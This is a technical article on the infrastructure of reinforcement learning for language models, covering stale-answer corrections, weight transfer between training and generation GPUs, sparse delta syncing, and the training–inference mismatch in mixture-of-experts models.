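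In October 2026, He and colleagues, at Ohio State University, published a mathematical analysis of the problem. They study how quickly the gradient of the expected score shrinks towards zero, which means that small changes to the policy no longer raise the score. After $N$ updates with step size $\eta$, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{N\eta} + c\,\eta + \frac{c^3\,\bar{\tau}_4\,\eta^4}{\big(\log(2c-1)\big)^2}$$

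Here $c > 1$ is the cap on the importance weights, and $\bar{\tau}_4$ is the average of the fourth power of the delay, measured in updates. The first term shrinks as training goes on, the second comes from gradient variance, and the third comes from the bias that capping introduces. The delay appears only in the third term because, without a cap, the importance weights would keep the gradient correct on average.

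Because the bound raises each delay to the fourth power, one answer delayed by 100 updates counts as much as 10,000 answers delayed by 10. In real systems, the longest answers tend to have the longest delays. Training keeps its usual rate of convergence as long as $\bar{\tau}_4$ grows no faster than $N^{3/2}$. If every answer has the same delay, that delay can grow in proportion to $N^{3/8}$, so a run 16 times as long can tolerate delays 2.8 times as long. The theory doesn't give a specific limit for a real run, because that depends on unknown constants.

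The analysis also led to a new way of capping weights. Existing methods often cap or drop answers one by one, while He and colleagues average the weights of all answers to a prompt and scale down the whole group if that average exceeds the cap. Suppose four answers have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4, and the cap is 1.2. A method called TIC-GRPO drops the fourth answer. The new method multiplies all four weights by 0.96, because their average is 1.25, and keeps nearly all the information.

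The assumptions leave out several features of real systems:

- The data must be unbiased. This excludes systems that drop answers for taking too long or being too stale, and He and colleagues name AReaL as one that filters in this way.
- All the answers in a group must come from one version, so the proof doesn't cover answers that AReaL or PipelineRL continues with new weights.
- The weights apply to whole answers, while LlamaRL and AReaL use a ratio for each token.
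- The updates are plain gradient steps, although most developers train with Adam.

He and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When every answer was 128 updates old, the smallest model scored 59.0 per cent on a set of maths problems with the new method, 55.4 with TIC-GRPO and 35.3 with ordinary GRPO. Without delay, all three methods had performed about equally. In a second test, delays averaged 140 to 160 updates and were longer for longer answers. Across six maths benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6 per cent with the new method, 58.0 with TIC-GRPO and 36.1 with GRPO.

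These delays look far larger than the limits in AReaL and DORA, but the units differ. He and colleagues count single updates, whereas $K$ counts training steps, each of which can contain several updates. Meituan's setup for the 32-billion-parameter model made 16 updates per step, so $K=3$ allows delays of about 48 updates. He and colleagues also simulated the delays, so their tests measure how well the policy learns from stale answers but not how much time an asynchronous system would save.

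## 2025–2026: Sending new weights to the generating machines

In asynchronous training, the generators run on their own GPUs and need a new copy of the policy after every update. According to *Delta Weight Sync*, from the documentation of the open-source reinforcement learning framework slime, when generation and training share GPUs, resharding moves only part of the weights, and one program can let another use data already in GPU memory by sending it a reference of about 64 bytes. With separate GPUs, the whole model has to cross a network.

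### How long a full copy takes

A trillion parameters in 16 bits take 2 TB. A network link of 400 Gb/s carries 50 GB per second, so sending them over one link takes 40 seconds. GPU servers often have one such link per GPU, however, and the links can work in parallel. The transfer then takes at least

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{R\,S}{N_t\,B},\; \frac{S}{N_g\,B}\right)$$

where $S$ is the size of the weights, $R$ the number of generating copies, $N_t$ the number of training GPUs, $N_g$ the number of GPUs in each generating copy and $B$ the speed of one link. The first term is the time for sending and the second the time for receiving. If the generators relay the weights to one another, the trainer sends them only once, and $R$ becomes 1. The table assumes 64 training GPUs, 32 GPUs per generating copy, and relays that forward each piece as soon as it arrives.

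| Route | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 40 s | 20 s |
| One generating copy, all links in use | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| 16 generating copies, trainer sends to each | 10 s | 5 s |
| 16 generating copies, with relaying | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |

Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports training steps of under five minutes for models of about this size. Forty seconds is 13 per cent of five minutes, and 1.3 seconds is about 0.4 per cent.

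Weights take much longer to send between data centres. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite a run spread over several locations in which sending the 62 GB of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on average. At that speed, 2 TB would take seven and a half hours.

### The steps of a full transfer

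Real transfers take longer than the minimum because the training and inference software store the same model differently. A typical transfer has these steps:

1. **Gather.** The training GPUs exchange their slices to reassemble each weight matrix.
2. **Convert.** The trainer renames and rearranges the weights. Megatron, for example, packs the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer into one, while the common Hugging Face format keeps them apart. The trainer may also convert the weights to 8 bits here.
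3. **Broadcast.** The trainer sends the converted weights in batches called buckets, so it never needs room for a second full model. It can prepare one bucket while sending another.
4. **Re-divide.** Each generating GPU picks out the rows or experts it needs and arranges them for its own software.
5. **Load and resume.** The inference engine pauses, overwrites the old weights and continues generating.

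Prime Intellect's older software gathered each layer on a single GPU and broadcast it from there. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model with 1.6 TB of 16-bit weights, this took 86.1 seconds, although the links could in theory have done it in one second. The test used 64 H200 GPUs for training and 32 more to run one copy of the model for generation.

The new version skips the gathering. At the start of the run, it records every operation the inference engine performs when loading a model and works out which bytes in the trainers' memory each generating GPU needs. After each update, the generating GPUs read those bytes directly. They convert one group of weights to 8 bits while the next is arriving, so most of the conversion adds no time.

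This cut the update to 9.3 seconds. Much of the remaining time was spent pausing the GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, they must all stop together, because if one stopped early, the others would be left waiting for its results. The GPUs checked for a pause only once every 32 rounds of work. Checking every round brought the total to 3.9 seconds, though Prime Intellect hasn't yet established whether the extra checks slow generation. The GPUs also received 2.2 times as much data as the simple sum predicts, so network transfer alone needed about 2.2 seconds.

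### Moonshot's checkpoint engine

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on H800 GPUs that alternated between training and generation. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, reports that separate software called the *checkpoint engine* moved the weights between the two in under 30 seconds. According to the software's documentation, updating K2 across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds.

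The checkpoint engine keeps slices of the weights in CPU memory. It copies them to GPU memory one bucket at a time and broadcasts each bucket to all its workers. The inference engine then copies the parts it needs from a shared buffer. These stages overlap if there is enough GPU memory for the extra buffers, and otherwise run one after another.

Broadcasting all the weights to every worker is simple, but it sends each worker many weights it won't use. A trillion 8-bit weights take 20 seconds to cross a single 400 Gb/s link, so if K2's weights were sent in 8-bit form, the transfer could account for much of the update time. The connection between a GPU and the rest of its server also limits speed, because copying from CPU memory and broadcasting can compete for it. Moonshot has not implemented a pipeline that runs all three stages at once, which would help mainly on hardware where copying and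 broadcasting don't compete.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists published weight-transfer times for other systems at roughly terabyte scale: at most 10 seconds for Ant Group's AWex and 740 seconds for slime. The set-ups differ, but the range suggests that software matters at least as much as link speed.

### Why most 16-bit weights stay the same

Another way to save time is to send less data. The optimiser updates a 32-bit copy of each weight, but the generators use only the value rounded to 16 bits, and one update is often too small to change the rounded value.

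BF16, the usual 16-bit format, has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1/64 and 1/32, they are 0.000122 apart. Suppose a weight has the BF16 value 0.019531. The next value up is 0.019653, and the rounding boundary is halfway between them, at 0.019592. With a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically changes a weight by about 0.000003 per update. After one update, the 32-bit copy of the weight rises to 0.019534, which still rounds to 0.019531, so there is no new value to send to the generators. The 32-bit copy passes the boundary only after 21 updates in the same direction.

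Other weights start closer to a boundary. If their starting points are spread evenly, about one in 40 weights of this size crosses a boundary at each update. Boundaries are farther apart for larger weights, so those weights change less often.

Measured figures are similar or lower. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and found that about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next. The share never fell below 98 per cent in 400 updates. About 99 per cent of the weights had non-zero gradients, so a lack of gradients doesn't explain why so few changed.

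SparseRL-Sync reports the same pattern in models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the 16-bit weights changed between transfers. This held for GRPO, two of its variants, asynchronous training and agent tasks. The changes were scattered across about 95 per cent of the weight matrices, so a system can't save much by skipping whole matrices or experts.

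### How much smaller the transfer becomes

A sparse transfer contains the position and new value of each changed weight. With 4 bytes for the position and 2 for the value, and a share $\rho$ of the weights changed, the data shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{2}{6\rho} = \frac{1}{3\rho}$$

If 1 per cent of a trillion weights change, the transfer is 60 GB instead of 2 TB and takes 1.2 seconds over one link. The method saves nothing once a third of the weights change.

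On four model sizes, SparseRL-Sync made the transfer 32 to 54 times smaller. Two kinds of lossless compression can raise this to 60 to 101 times. Storing each changed position as its distance from the previous one usually takes 2 bytes instead of 4, and standard compression reduces the new values to 60 to 70 per cent of their size. Because the system sends exact values instead of differences, the generators get the same weights as from a full transfer. Hu and colleagues at Scitix checked this bit by bit at every transfer of a 500-step run.

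The broadcast itself speeds up by less. For a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s, it was 10.6 times as fast on a fast network and 20 times as fast on a slow one, where the time fell from 45.6 seconds to 2.3. These tests didn't use the extra compression. Hu and colleagues projected the times for the 671-billion-parameter model from the smaller model.

### Finding and loading the changes

To find the changes, the trainer has to compare the new weights with the old ones, but the optimiser has already overwritten the old ones. For sparse transfers, slime and verl keep an extra copy of the old weights in CPU memory, which takes 2 TB for a trillion 16-bit weights. Developers at Hugging Face tried to avoid the comparison by using Adam's running averages to predict which weights would change. Their *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports that this found only about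 30 per cent of the changes, so they too compare against a stored copy.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, instead calculate the old weights by running the optimiser backwards. AdamW, a common version of Adam, also shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If $\theta_t$ is the weight after update $t$, then before the update it was

$$\theta_{t-1} = \frac{\theta_t + \eta_t\,\hat{m}_t/(\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\epsilon)}{1-\eta_t\lambda}$$

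where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the shrinking, $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ the corrected running averages of the gradient and its square. The trainer still has all these numbers after the update. AReaL-DTE reconstructs a small group of weights, compares it with the new version, discards it and moves on. The formula is exact on paper, but computers round intermediate results, so in principle the system could miss a change very close to a rounding boundary.

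AReaL-DTE also works out where each changed weight belongs on the generating GPUs, so they can write the new values directly into place. Many other systems mark the unchanged weights in a full-sized matrix and pass it through the inference engine's ordinary loading code, which takes longer.

The table gives the reported effect on synchronisation within a cluster. The times for SparseRL-Sync cover only the broadcast, on the slower network.

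| System | Model | 16-bit weights changed | Full transfer | Sparse transfer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseRL-Sync | 106B | about 1% | 45.6 s | 2.3 s | 20× |
| AReaL-DTE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | under 2% | 83–89 s | 12 s | about 7× |
| slime | GLM-4.7, 355B | 2–3% | 50 s | 22.6 s | 2.2× |
| verl | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–3% | 36.9 s | 12.0 s | 3.1× |

In slime, the data shrank about 30-fold, but the update became only 2.2 times as fast. The developer nanjiangwill (2026) reports in *feat: delta compression for weight sync* that the data fell from 170 GB to 5.9 GB. (All of GLM-4.7's 16-bit weights would take 710 GB, so these figures may cover only one of several senders.) Much of the remaining time was spent handling the changes. Each call to the inference engine's loading code took about 2 milliseconds. Loading the changes in larger batches cut the number of calls from 1,110 to 128 and the update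 time from 37.8 seconds to 30.3, before further improvements.

verl's *Delta Weight Sync* explains how it avoids some of this overhead. Each training GPU compares only its own slice of the weights and sends on only the changes, so the GPUs never have to reassemble full matrices. An earlier version that reassembled them first was slower at every model size tested.

AReaL-DTE's sevenfold speedup is partly due to a slow baseline, ByteCheckpoint, which saves and loads complete models. ByteCheckpoint took over 80 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, while verl's ordinary full broadcast took 23 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model on different hardware. AReaL-DTE was also about five times as fast as a sparse system based on Miahi and Belilovsky's method, and this comparison is better evidence for its design. AReaL-DTE's peak GPU memory use was about 41 per cent lower than that of the next-lowest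 system.

Inside a well-connected cluster, speeding up the full transfer may help more than sending only the changes. Prime Intellect moved all 1.6 TB of GLM-5.2 in 3.9 seconds, while slime took longer to send just the changes to a model less than half that size. Sparse transfer matters far more between clusters. At 1 Gb/s, Peng and colleagues estimate that updating the 30-billion-parameter model takes 71 to 80 seconds with AReaL-DTE and 18 minutes with a full copy. They added measured storage transfer times to measured local processing times rather than timing complete runs between clusters. Even at 10 Gb/s, AReaL-DTE's updates took 68 to 99 per cent as long as the rest of the training step.

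Generation can continue during part of a slow weight update. Hugging Face's trainer uploads the changes to shared storage while the generators keep using the old weights, which makes their answers slightly staler. In one example, the update took 9.4 seconds but generation paused for only 1.1 seconds.

### When sparsity would fail

The savings depend on small updates and coarse rounding. With a learning rate ten times higher, about a quarter of the weights in the rounding example would change at every update, and the sparse transfer would be only about a quarter smaller than the full one. Reinforcement learning rarely uses such high rates to train all of a model's weights. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. LoRA uses higher rates, and nearly all its added weights change at every step, but they are so few that SparseRL-Sync sends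 them in full.

Number format has a large effect. SparseRL-Sync's developers measured the share of values that changed in the same 30-billion-parameter model:

| Format | Values changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than BF16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Sending 32-bit weights would therefore remove the benefit, while 8-bit generation increases it. Baseten, which hosts AI models, found that about 0.09 per cent of stored values differed between two versions of GLM-5.3, and compressed 717 GiB of comparison data to 1.55 GiB.

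Changes also accumulate if the trainer makes many updates between transfers. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, over 98 per cent of weights were still unchanged after eight updates. They attribute this to the way Adam limits the size of each update, so other optimisers may behave differently.

### When a generator misses an update

With full transfers, a generator that misses one version receives everything it needs with the next. Sparse transfers don't guarantee this. Suppose a generator has version 7, misses version 8 and then receives the changes from version 8 to version 9. Any weight that changed in version 8 but not in version 9 keeps its version 7 value, so the generator runs a mixture of versions that the trainer never produced.

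The mixture can be worse if the system sends differences. By default, slime's June 2026 redesign sends the XOR of the old and new weights, which is zero wherever their bits match. The long runs of zeros compress well, but applying this difference to the wrong version produces wrong values, and applying it twice restores the old weights. slime can instead send the new values themselves, which take more space but are safe to apply again after an interruption.

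To catch such errors, slime labels each set of changes with the version it applies to and loads it only on that version. After loading, it also computes a checksum (a short number derived from the data) for every weight matrix and stops with an error if any checksum doesn't match the trainer's. AReaL-DTE uses similar checks for transfers between clusters and announces a new version only once all the training GPUs have reported on their parts.

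A generator that has fallen behind can catch up by loading the missing changes in order, provided they are still in storage. Hugging Face's software also saves a full copy at every tenth transfer by default, so a new or restarted generator needs only the latest full copy and at most nine sets of changes. For a trillion weights with 1 per cent changing each time, the generator would load up to 2.5 TB. A full copy also lets the trainer delete older changes. vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* makes this point about a similar design that its developers have not yet enabled.

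A generator can also copy the weights from another generator that is already up to date. LMSYS (2025) describes this for SGLang, an inference engine similar to vLLM, and Moonshot's checkpoint engine has a mode for it. Moonshot's software sends the weights from the running generators' CPU memory, so those generators can keep working. But one GPU receives all the data and then broadcasts it to the others, which Moonshot acknowledges is slower than it could be.

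## 2025–2026: Mixture-of-experts models and numerical mismatch

Kimi K2, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models whose weights take a terabyte or more in 16 bits, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was dense. An MoE model needs far less computation per token, but reinforcement learning on it is less stable. This is because a tiny rounding difference between the generation software and the training software can send a token through different weights.

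### Many weights, few in use

In each layer of a dense transformer, every token passes through the same block of large matrices. An MoE layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write this as

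$$s = xW_r,\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input for one token, $W_r$ is the router's weights, and $s$ is a list with one score per expert. The set $\mathcal{K}$ contains the experts with the highest scores, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is that output's share in the result $y$.

DeepSeek V3 has 256 such experts in most layers. Each token uses eight of them plus one that all tokens share, so it uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Processing a token takes 74 billion operations, compared with 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA says developers of frontier models have converged on MoE designs for pre-training because they need less computation. Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model described in *Every Step Evolves* (2025) by Ant Group's Ling Team, uses about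 50 billion parameters per token.

Memory still depends on the total, so training DeepSeek V3 takes 10.7 TB, compared with 6.5 TB for Llama 3.1 405B.

Generation also benefits less than the arithmetic suggests. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, explains that computing time depends on the parameters in use, while the time for reading weights depends on the total. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit only at a batch of

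$$n = \frac{F}{W}\cdot\frac{\Psi}{\Psi_a}$$

answers, where $F$ is a GPU's arithmetic speed, $W$ its memory bandwidth, $\Psi$ the total number of parameters and $\Psi_a$ the number in use. For a dense model on H100s, this was about 295 answers. For DeepSeek V3 it is about 5,350.

Even a small batch can use most of a model's experts. In NVIDIA's GRPO run of DeepSeek V3 on 256 H100s, each copy of the model used for generation handled 64 answers. If experts were chosen at random, 64 tokens would use 87 per cent of the experts in each layer, so the GPUs would read almost the whole model to add one token to each answer.

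### Expert parallelism and uneven load

Expert parallelism gives each GPU a few complete experts from every MoE layer. A layer then works like this:

1. The router scores the experts for the tokens on its own GPU.
2. The GPUs send each token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts. This is an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU may send different data to every other.
3. The experts process the tokens they receive.
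4. A second all-to-all exchange returns the results, and the original GPU combines them.

The backward pass needs both exchanges again. Tensor parallelism would instead cut the experts' matrices, which are already small, into even smaller pieces.

Sending tokens to their experts and back can take longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which take up 14 KB at 16 bits each. Sending them to eight experts and back moves 229 KB per layer, or 13 MB over the model's 58 MoE layers. If all eight experts are on other nodes, this takes 0.27 milliseconds over a 400 Gb/s link, while an H100 at peak speed does the token's arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds. Over NVLink, the exchange would take about 0.03 milliseconds. Software can reduce the traffic by sending each token only once to each node or by using 8-bit activations.

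NVIDIA recommends systems such as its GB300 NVL72, where NVLink carries most of this traffic. When pre-training DeepSeek V3, NVIDIA's software kept 98.5 per cent of its per-GPU speed as the number of GPUs rose from 256 to 1,024. NVIDIA's GRPO runs on the same model scaled far less well because their batches were small.

Some experts also receive more tokens than others. If 32 GPUs hold eight experts each and the busiest GPU receives twice the average number of tokens, the other GPUs have to wait for it, and the experts' computation takes twice as long as it would with an even load. The busiest GPU also needs more memory for activations. Developers often even out the load in pre-training by adding a bias to each expert's router score and lowering it when the expert receives too many tokens. A reinforcement learning run on mathematics alone may bring the imbalance back, because its prompts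 are less varied. The Ling Team kept Ring-1T's router bias fixed during reinforcement learning.

Uneven load across experts matters less when a model generates in small batches. If it generates 64 answers at once and sends each token to eight of 256 experts, an expert receives two tokens per step on average, and random routing would leave 13 per cent of the experts with none. An expert with five tokens takes hardly longer than an expert with one, because reading its weights takes most of the time.

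### Two probabilities for the same token

Most reinforcement learning systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron or FSDP. The two programs give slightly different probabilities even when the weights and text are identical, a discrepancy called training–inference mismatch.

The numerical mismatch arises because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, BF16 has no value between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. Adding the two 0.003s first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. GPU programs, known as kernels, usually add in 32 bits, which makes the rounding errors far smaller, but these errors recur in every layer.

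The generation and training programs use different kernels, which add numbers in different orders. Many kernels also change the order with batch size, so a token's probability can depend on which other answers the GPU is processing. Splitting a layer across a different number of GPUs changes the order too, so resharding between generation and training adds another difference.

PPO and GRPO assume that the trainer has the correct probability of each token under the policy that generated it. When the generation and training software compute different probabilities, even training that uses every answer immediately isn't truly on-policy, because the answers don't come from exactly the policy being updated. DPO avoids this problem because it generates no text during training and the same software can compute all its probabilities.

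Ma and colleagues measured the gap on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, totalling about 20 million tokens. SGLang generated the answers, and Megatron then computed probabilities for the same text. On average, a token's log-probability was higher in SGLang than in Megatron by 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B and by 0.00154 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

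A gap of 0.00064 is only 0.06 per cent per token, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gaps in log-probability add up. Over 10,000 tokens, the average gap is 6.4 for the dense model, so Megatron gives a typical answer a probability about 600 times lower than SGLang did. For the MoE model, the gap is 15.4, or a factor of about 4.6 million.

A few tokens also differ by much more than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that in batches from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest gap in log-probability was often close to 1.0, meaning that the two probabilities for a single token differed by a factor of about 2.7. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the most likely next token was "that" in the generation software but a colon and a new line in the training software.

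### Why routing makes it worse

A small change in the input to a dense model causes a small change in its output, but in a mixture-of-experts model it can cause a larger one, because the router either selects an expert or doesn't. Suppose a router sends each token to the two experts with the highest scores, and the second and third highest scores for one token are 2.3102 and 2.3101. A rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. That changes the input to every later layer, where other routers may also switch experts.

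In Ma and colleagues' test, about 10 per cent of the routers chose different experts in SGLang and Megatron, and 94 per cent of tokens were sent to different experts in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that rounding explains the many small differences, while different expert choices cause many of the large ones.

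Training also changes the routing. Zheng, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that about 10 per cent of the experts a 30-billion-parameter model used for the same answer changed after a single update. The ratios in GRPO then compare probabilities from two different sets of experts, even if the same program computes both probabilities.

### Runs that fail because of mismatch

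VeXact is a generation engine built to isolate numerical mismatch from the other causes of failure in reinforcement learning runs. Its probabilities match those of the training software bit for bit, because it uses the same model code as the trainer and batch-invariant kernels, which group and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels are slower than ordinary ones, which choose the fastest arrangement for each batch.

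Two runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 H100s with REINFORCE, differing only in their generation engine. Both made one update per batch so that no answer was stale. The run with vLLM improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 29.3 to 6.7 per cent. The run with VeXact reached a reward of 0.753 and a score of 53.4 per cent.

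GRPO also failed with vLLM on a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model. GRPO's clipped ratio needs the probability of each token under the old weights, which the trainer can recompute or take from the generation software's records. With recomputed values, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered and then fell to almost zero. With recorded values, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

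The mismatch remains whether the trainer recomputes the token probabilities or uses those recorded during generation. Recomputed values come from a slightly different policy from the one that generated the answer. Recorded values are correct for the generated tokens, but the trainer still adjusts the weights according to its own probabilities, and the effect in the generation software may differ. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 per cent of the changes in token probabilities went in the wrong direction. The usual monitoring can also miss the problem. With recomputed values, the measured distance between the new and old policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

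Researchers disagree on whether the mismatch grows during training. The Ling Team derives conditions under which it increases by at least a fixed percentage per step. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant and only the part due to stale weights grew. But they trained dense models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 40 steps, so their result may not hold for long runs on MoE models.

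### Weighting and dropping tokens

Importance sampling can correct for mismatch as it does for stale answers. Let $p_t$ be the training software's probability for a token and $q_t$ the generation software's, both under the weights that wrote it. The trainer multiplies the token's part of the gradient by

$$k_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

A few tokens have very large ratios, which can make the corrected gradient vary wildly. To limit this, Feng Yao and colleagues proposed using truncated importance sampling (TIS) in 2025, which replaces the ratio with $\min(k_t, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap. The Ling Team's IcePop instead keeps the ratio if it lies between 0.5 and 5 and otherwise drops the token from the update.

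| Ratio $k_t$ | Weight under TIS, with a cap of 2 | Weight under IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |

Neither method slows generation. Both need $p_t$, which usually requires an extra forward pass in the trainer, though many systems already run one. Capping introduces bias, as it does with stale answers, and IcePop also loses the training signal from the tokens it drops.

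The Ling Team compared IcePop with TIS on a 16.8-billion-parameter MoE model, and IcePop scored a relative 6 per cent or so higher on AIME 2025. On Ring-1T, training with ordinary GRPO became unstable, and both the gradients and the mismatch grew rapidly, while IcePop kept both under control. The team acknowledges in *Every Step Evolves* that the remaining mismatch could still cause instability. They used IcePop for the reasoning stage of Ring-1T's training but ordinary GRPO for the later preference stage, which had smaller batches and shorter answers.

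In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested IcePop for longer on a 104-billion-parameter MoE model, in a project that also included a trillion-parameter run. Training collapsed within about 800 steps without correction and failed near step 2,700 with IcePop. It remained stable when they used a single weight, the trainer's current probability divided by the one the generation software recorded, capped at 5. LlamaRL uses the same kind of weight, which also avoids the extra forward pass. The weight may not have been enough by itself, since another run crashed when they removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

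Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. If the two programs disagree by a given amount before the scores become probabilities, the ratio moves a lot for an uncertain token but barely at all for one with a probability near 1. A ratio of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable when $p_t$ is 0.3 but a sign of severe disagreement when it is 0.99. Their calibrated importance sampling (CIS) uses the weight

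$$\min\big(k_t,\; 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\big)$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 1.02 for one with probability 0.99.

A badly chosen cap can be worse than leaving the mismatch uncorrected. With a fixed cap of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as CIS did, one model's average score fell to 8.9 per cent. The model had scored 28.9 per cent before reinforcement learning and 31.0 per cent after training without any correction.

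### Ratios for whole answers

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Zheng and colleagues, replaces GRPO's separate ratio for each token with one for the whole answer:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{seq}} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer $y$ in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so one badly mismatched token has little influence. If the probability of one token in a 10,000-token answer triples and the rest stay the same, $\rho_{\mathrm{seq}}$ is 1.0001. The clipping range is correspondingly narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, and clipping removes a whole answer at a time.

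In the Qwen team's experiments with a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, GRPO converged properly only when the trainer reused recorded expert choices, whereas GSPO was stable without them. Ma and colleagues tested a similar model with eight updates per batch. GRPO collapsed at step 120, with a best average score of 48.8 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. GSPO did not collapse and reached 66.8 per cent.

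The new ratio may not explain the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly identical learning curves for GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, as long as clipping stayed in place. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, GSPO kept the policy's answers varied but did little to make them longer, which is a drawback for models that still have to learn to reason at length.

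Zheng and colleagues suggest, from intuition, that GSPO could use the generation software's probabilities directly and save the trainer a forward pass. The measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B raise doubts about this. An average gap of 0.00154 per token would give a ratio of about 0.9985 before the first update, which is already outside the clipping range. Clipping would then exclude many below-average answers from the start, unless developers widened the range.

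### Replaying the expert choices

Routing replay makes the trainer use the same experts as the generation software. Ma and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, call their version rollout routing replay (R3). The generation software records which experts each token used in each layer. During training, the router still computes its own scores, but $\mathcal{K}$ is the recorded set instead of the set of experts with the highest scores. Gradients still reach the router because the shares $g_i$ depend on its new scores.

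For Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay cut the average gap from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's 0.00064, and made large differences about a tenth as common. Ma and colleagues report that R3 prevented collapse, outperformed both GSPO and TIS, and slowed training by only 3.45 per cent. One byte can identify each choice among 256 experts, so recording DeepSeek V3's choices would take only 464 bytes per token, or 30 MB for an answer of 65,536 tokens.

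Zheng and colleagues had used an earlier form of replay and welcomed GSPO partly because it made replay unnecessary. They object that replay takes memory and communication and can limit what the model learns, since the trainer must keep using old expert choices. Five months later, the Qwen team viewed replay more favourably. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that correcting each token separately approximates correcting the whole answer well only while the probabilities stay close, and that changes of expert break this condition. It distinguishes vanilla replay, which reuses the choices the training software made under the old weights and helps with staleness, from rollout replay, which uses the generation software's choices and also reduces the mismatch.

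### More precise arithmetic

FP16, the other common 16-bit format, spaces its values eight times as closely as BF16, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. But FP16 covers a much narrower range. Its largest value is 65,504, and it rounds gradients below about 0.00000003 to zero.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16 for both generation and training. To preserve small gradients, the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient is too large for FP16, the trainer lowers the factor. Most training software already supports this scaling, so switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code and no extra memory. However, FP16's finer spacing between values makes sparse weight transfers larger.

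The evidence for FP16 is mixed. According to VeXact's developers, two research groups found that FP16 made reinforcement learning more stable. In Yu and colleagues' tests on three MoE models, FP16 raised the average score by less than 0.3 points over training without correction, which is within the variation between runs. Finer rounding makes router mismatches less frequent but may not eliminate them.

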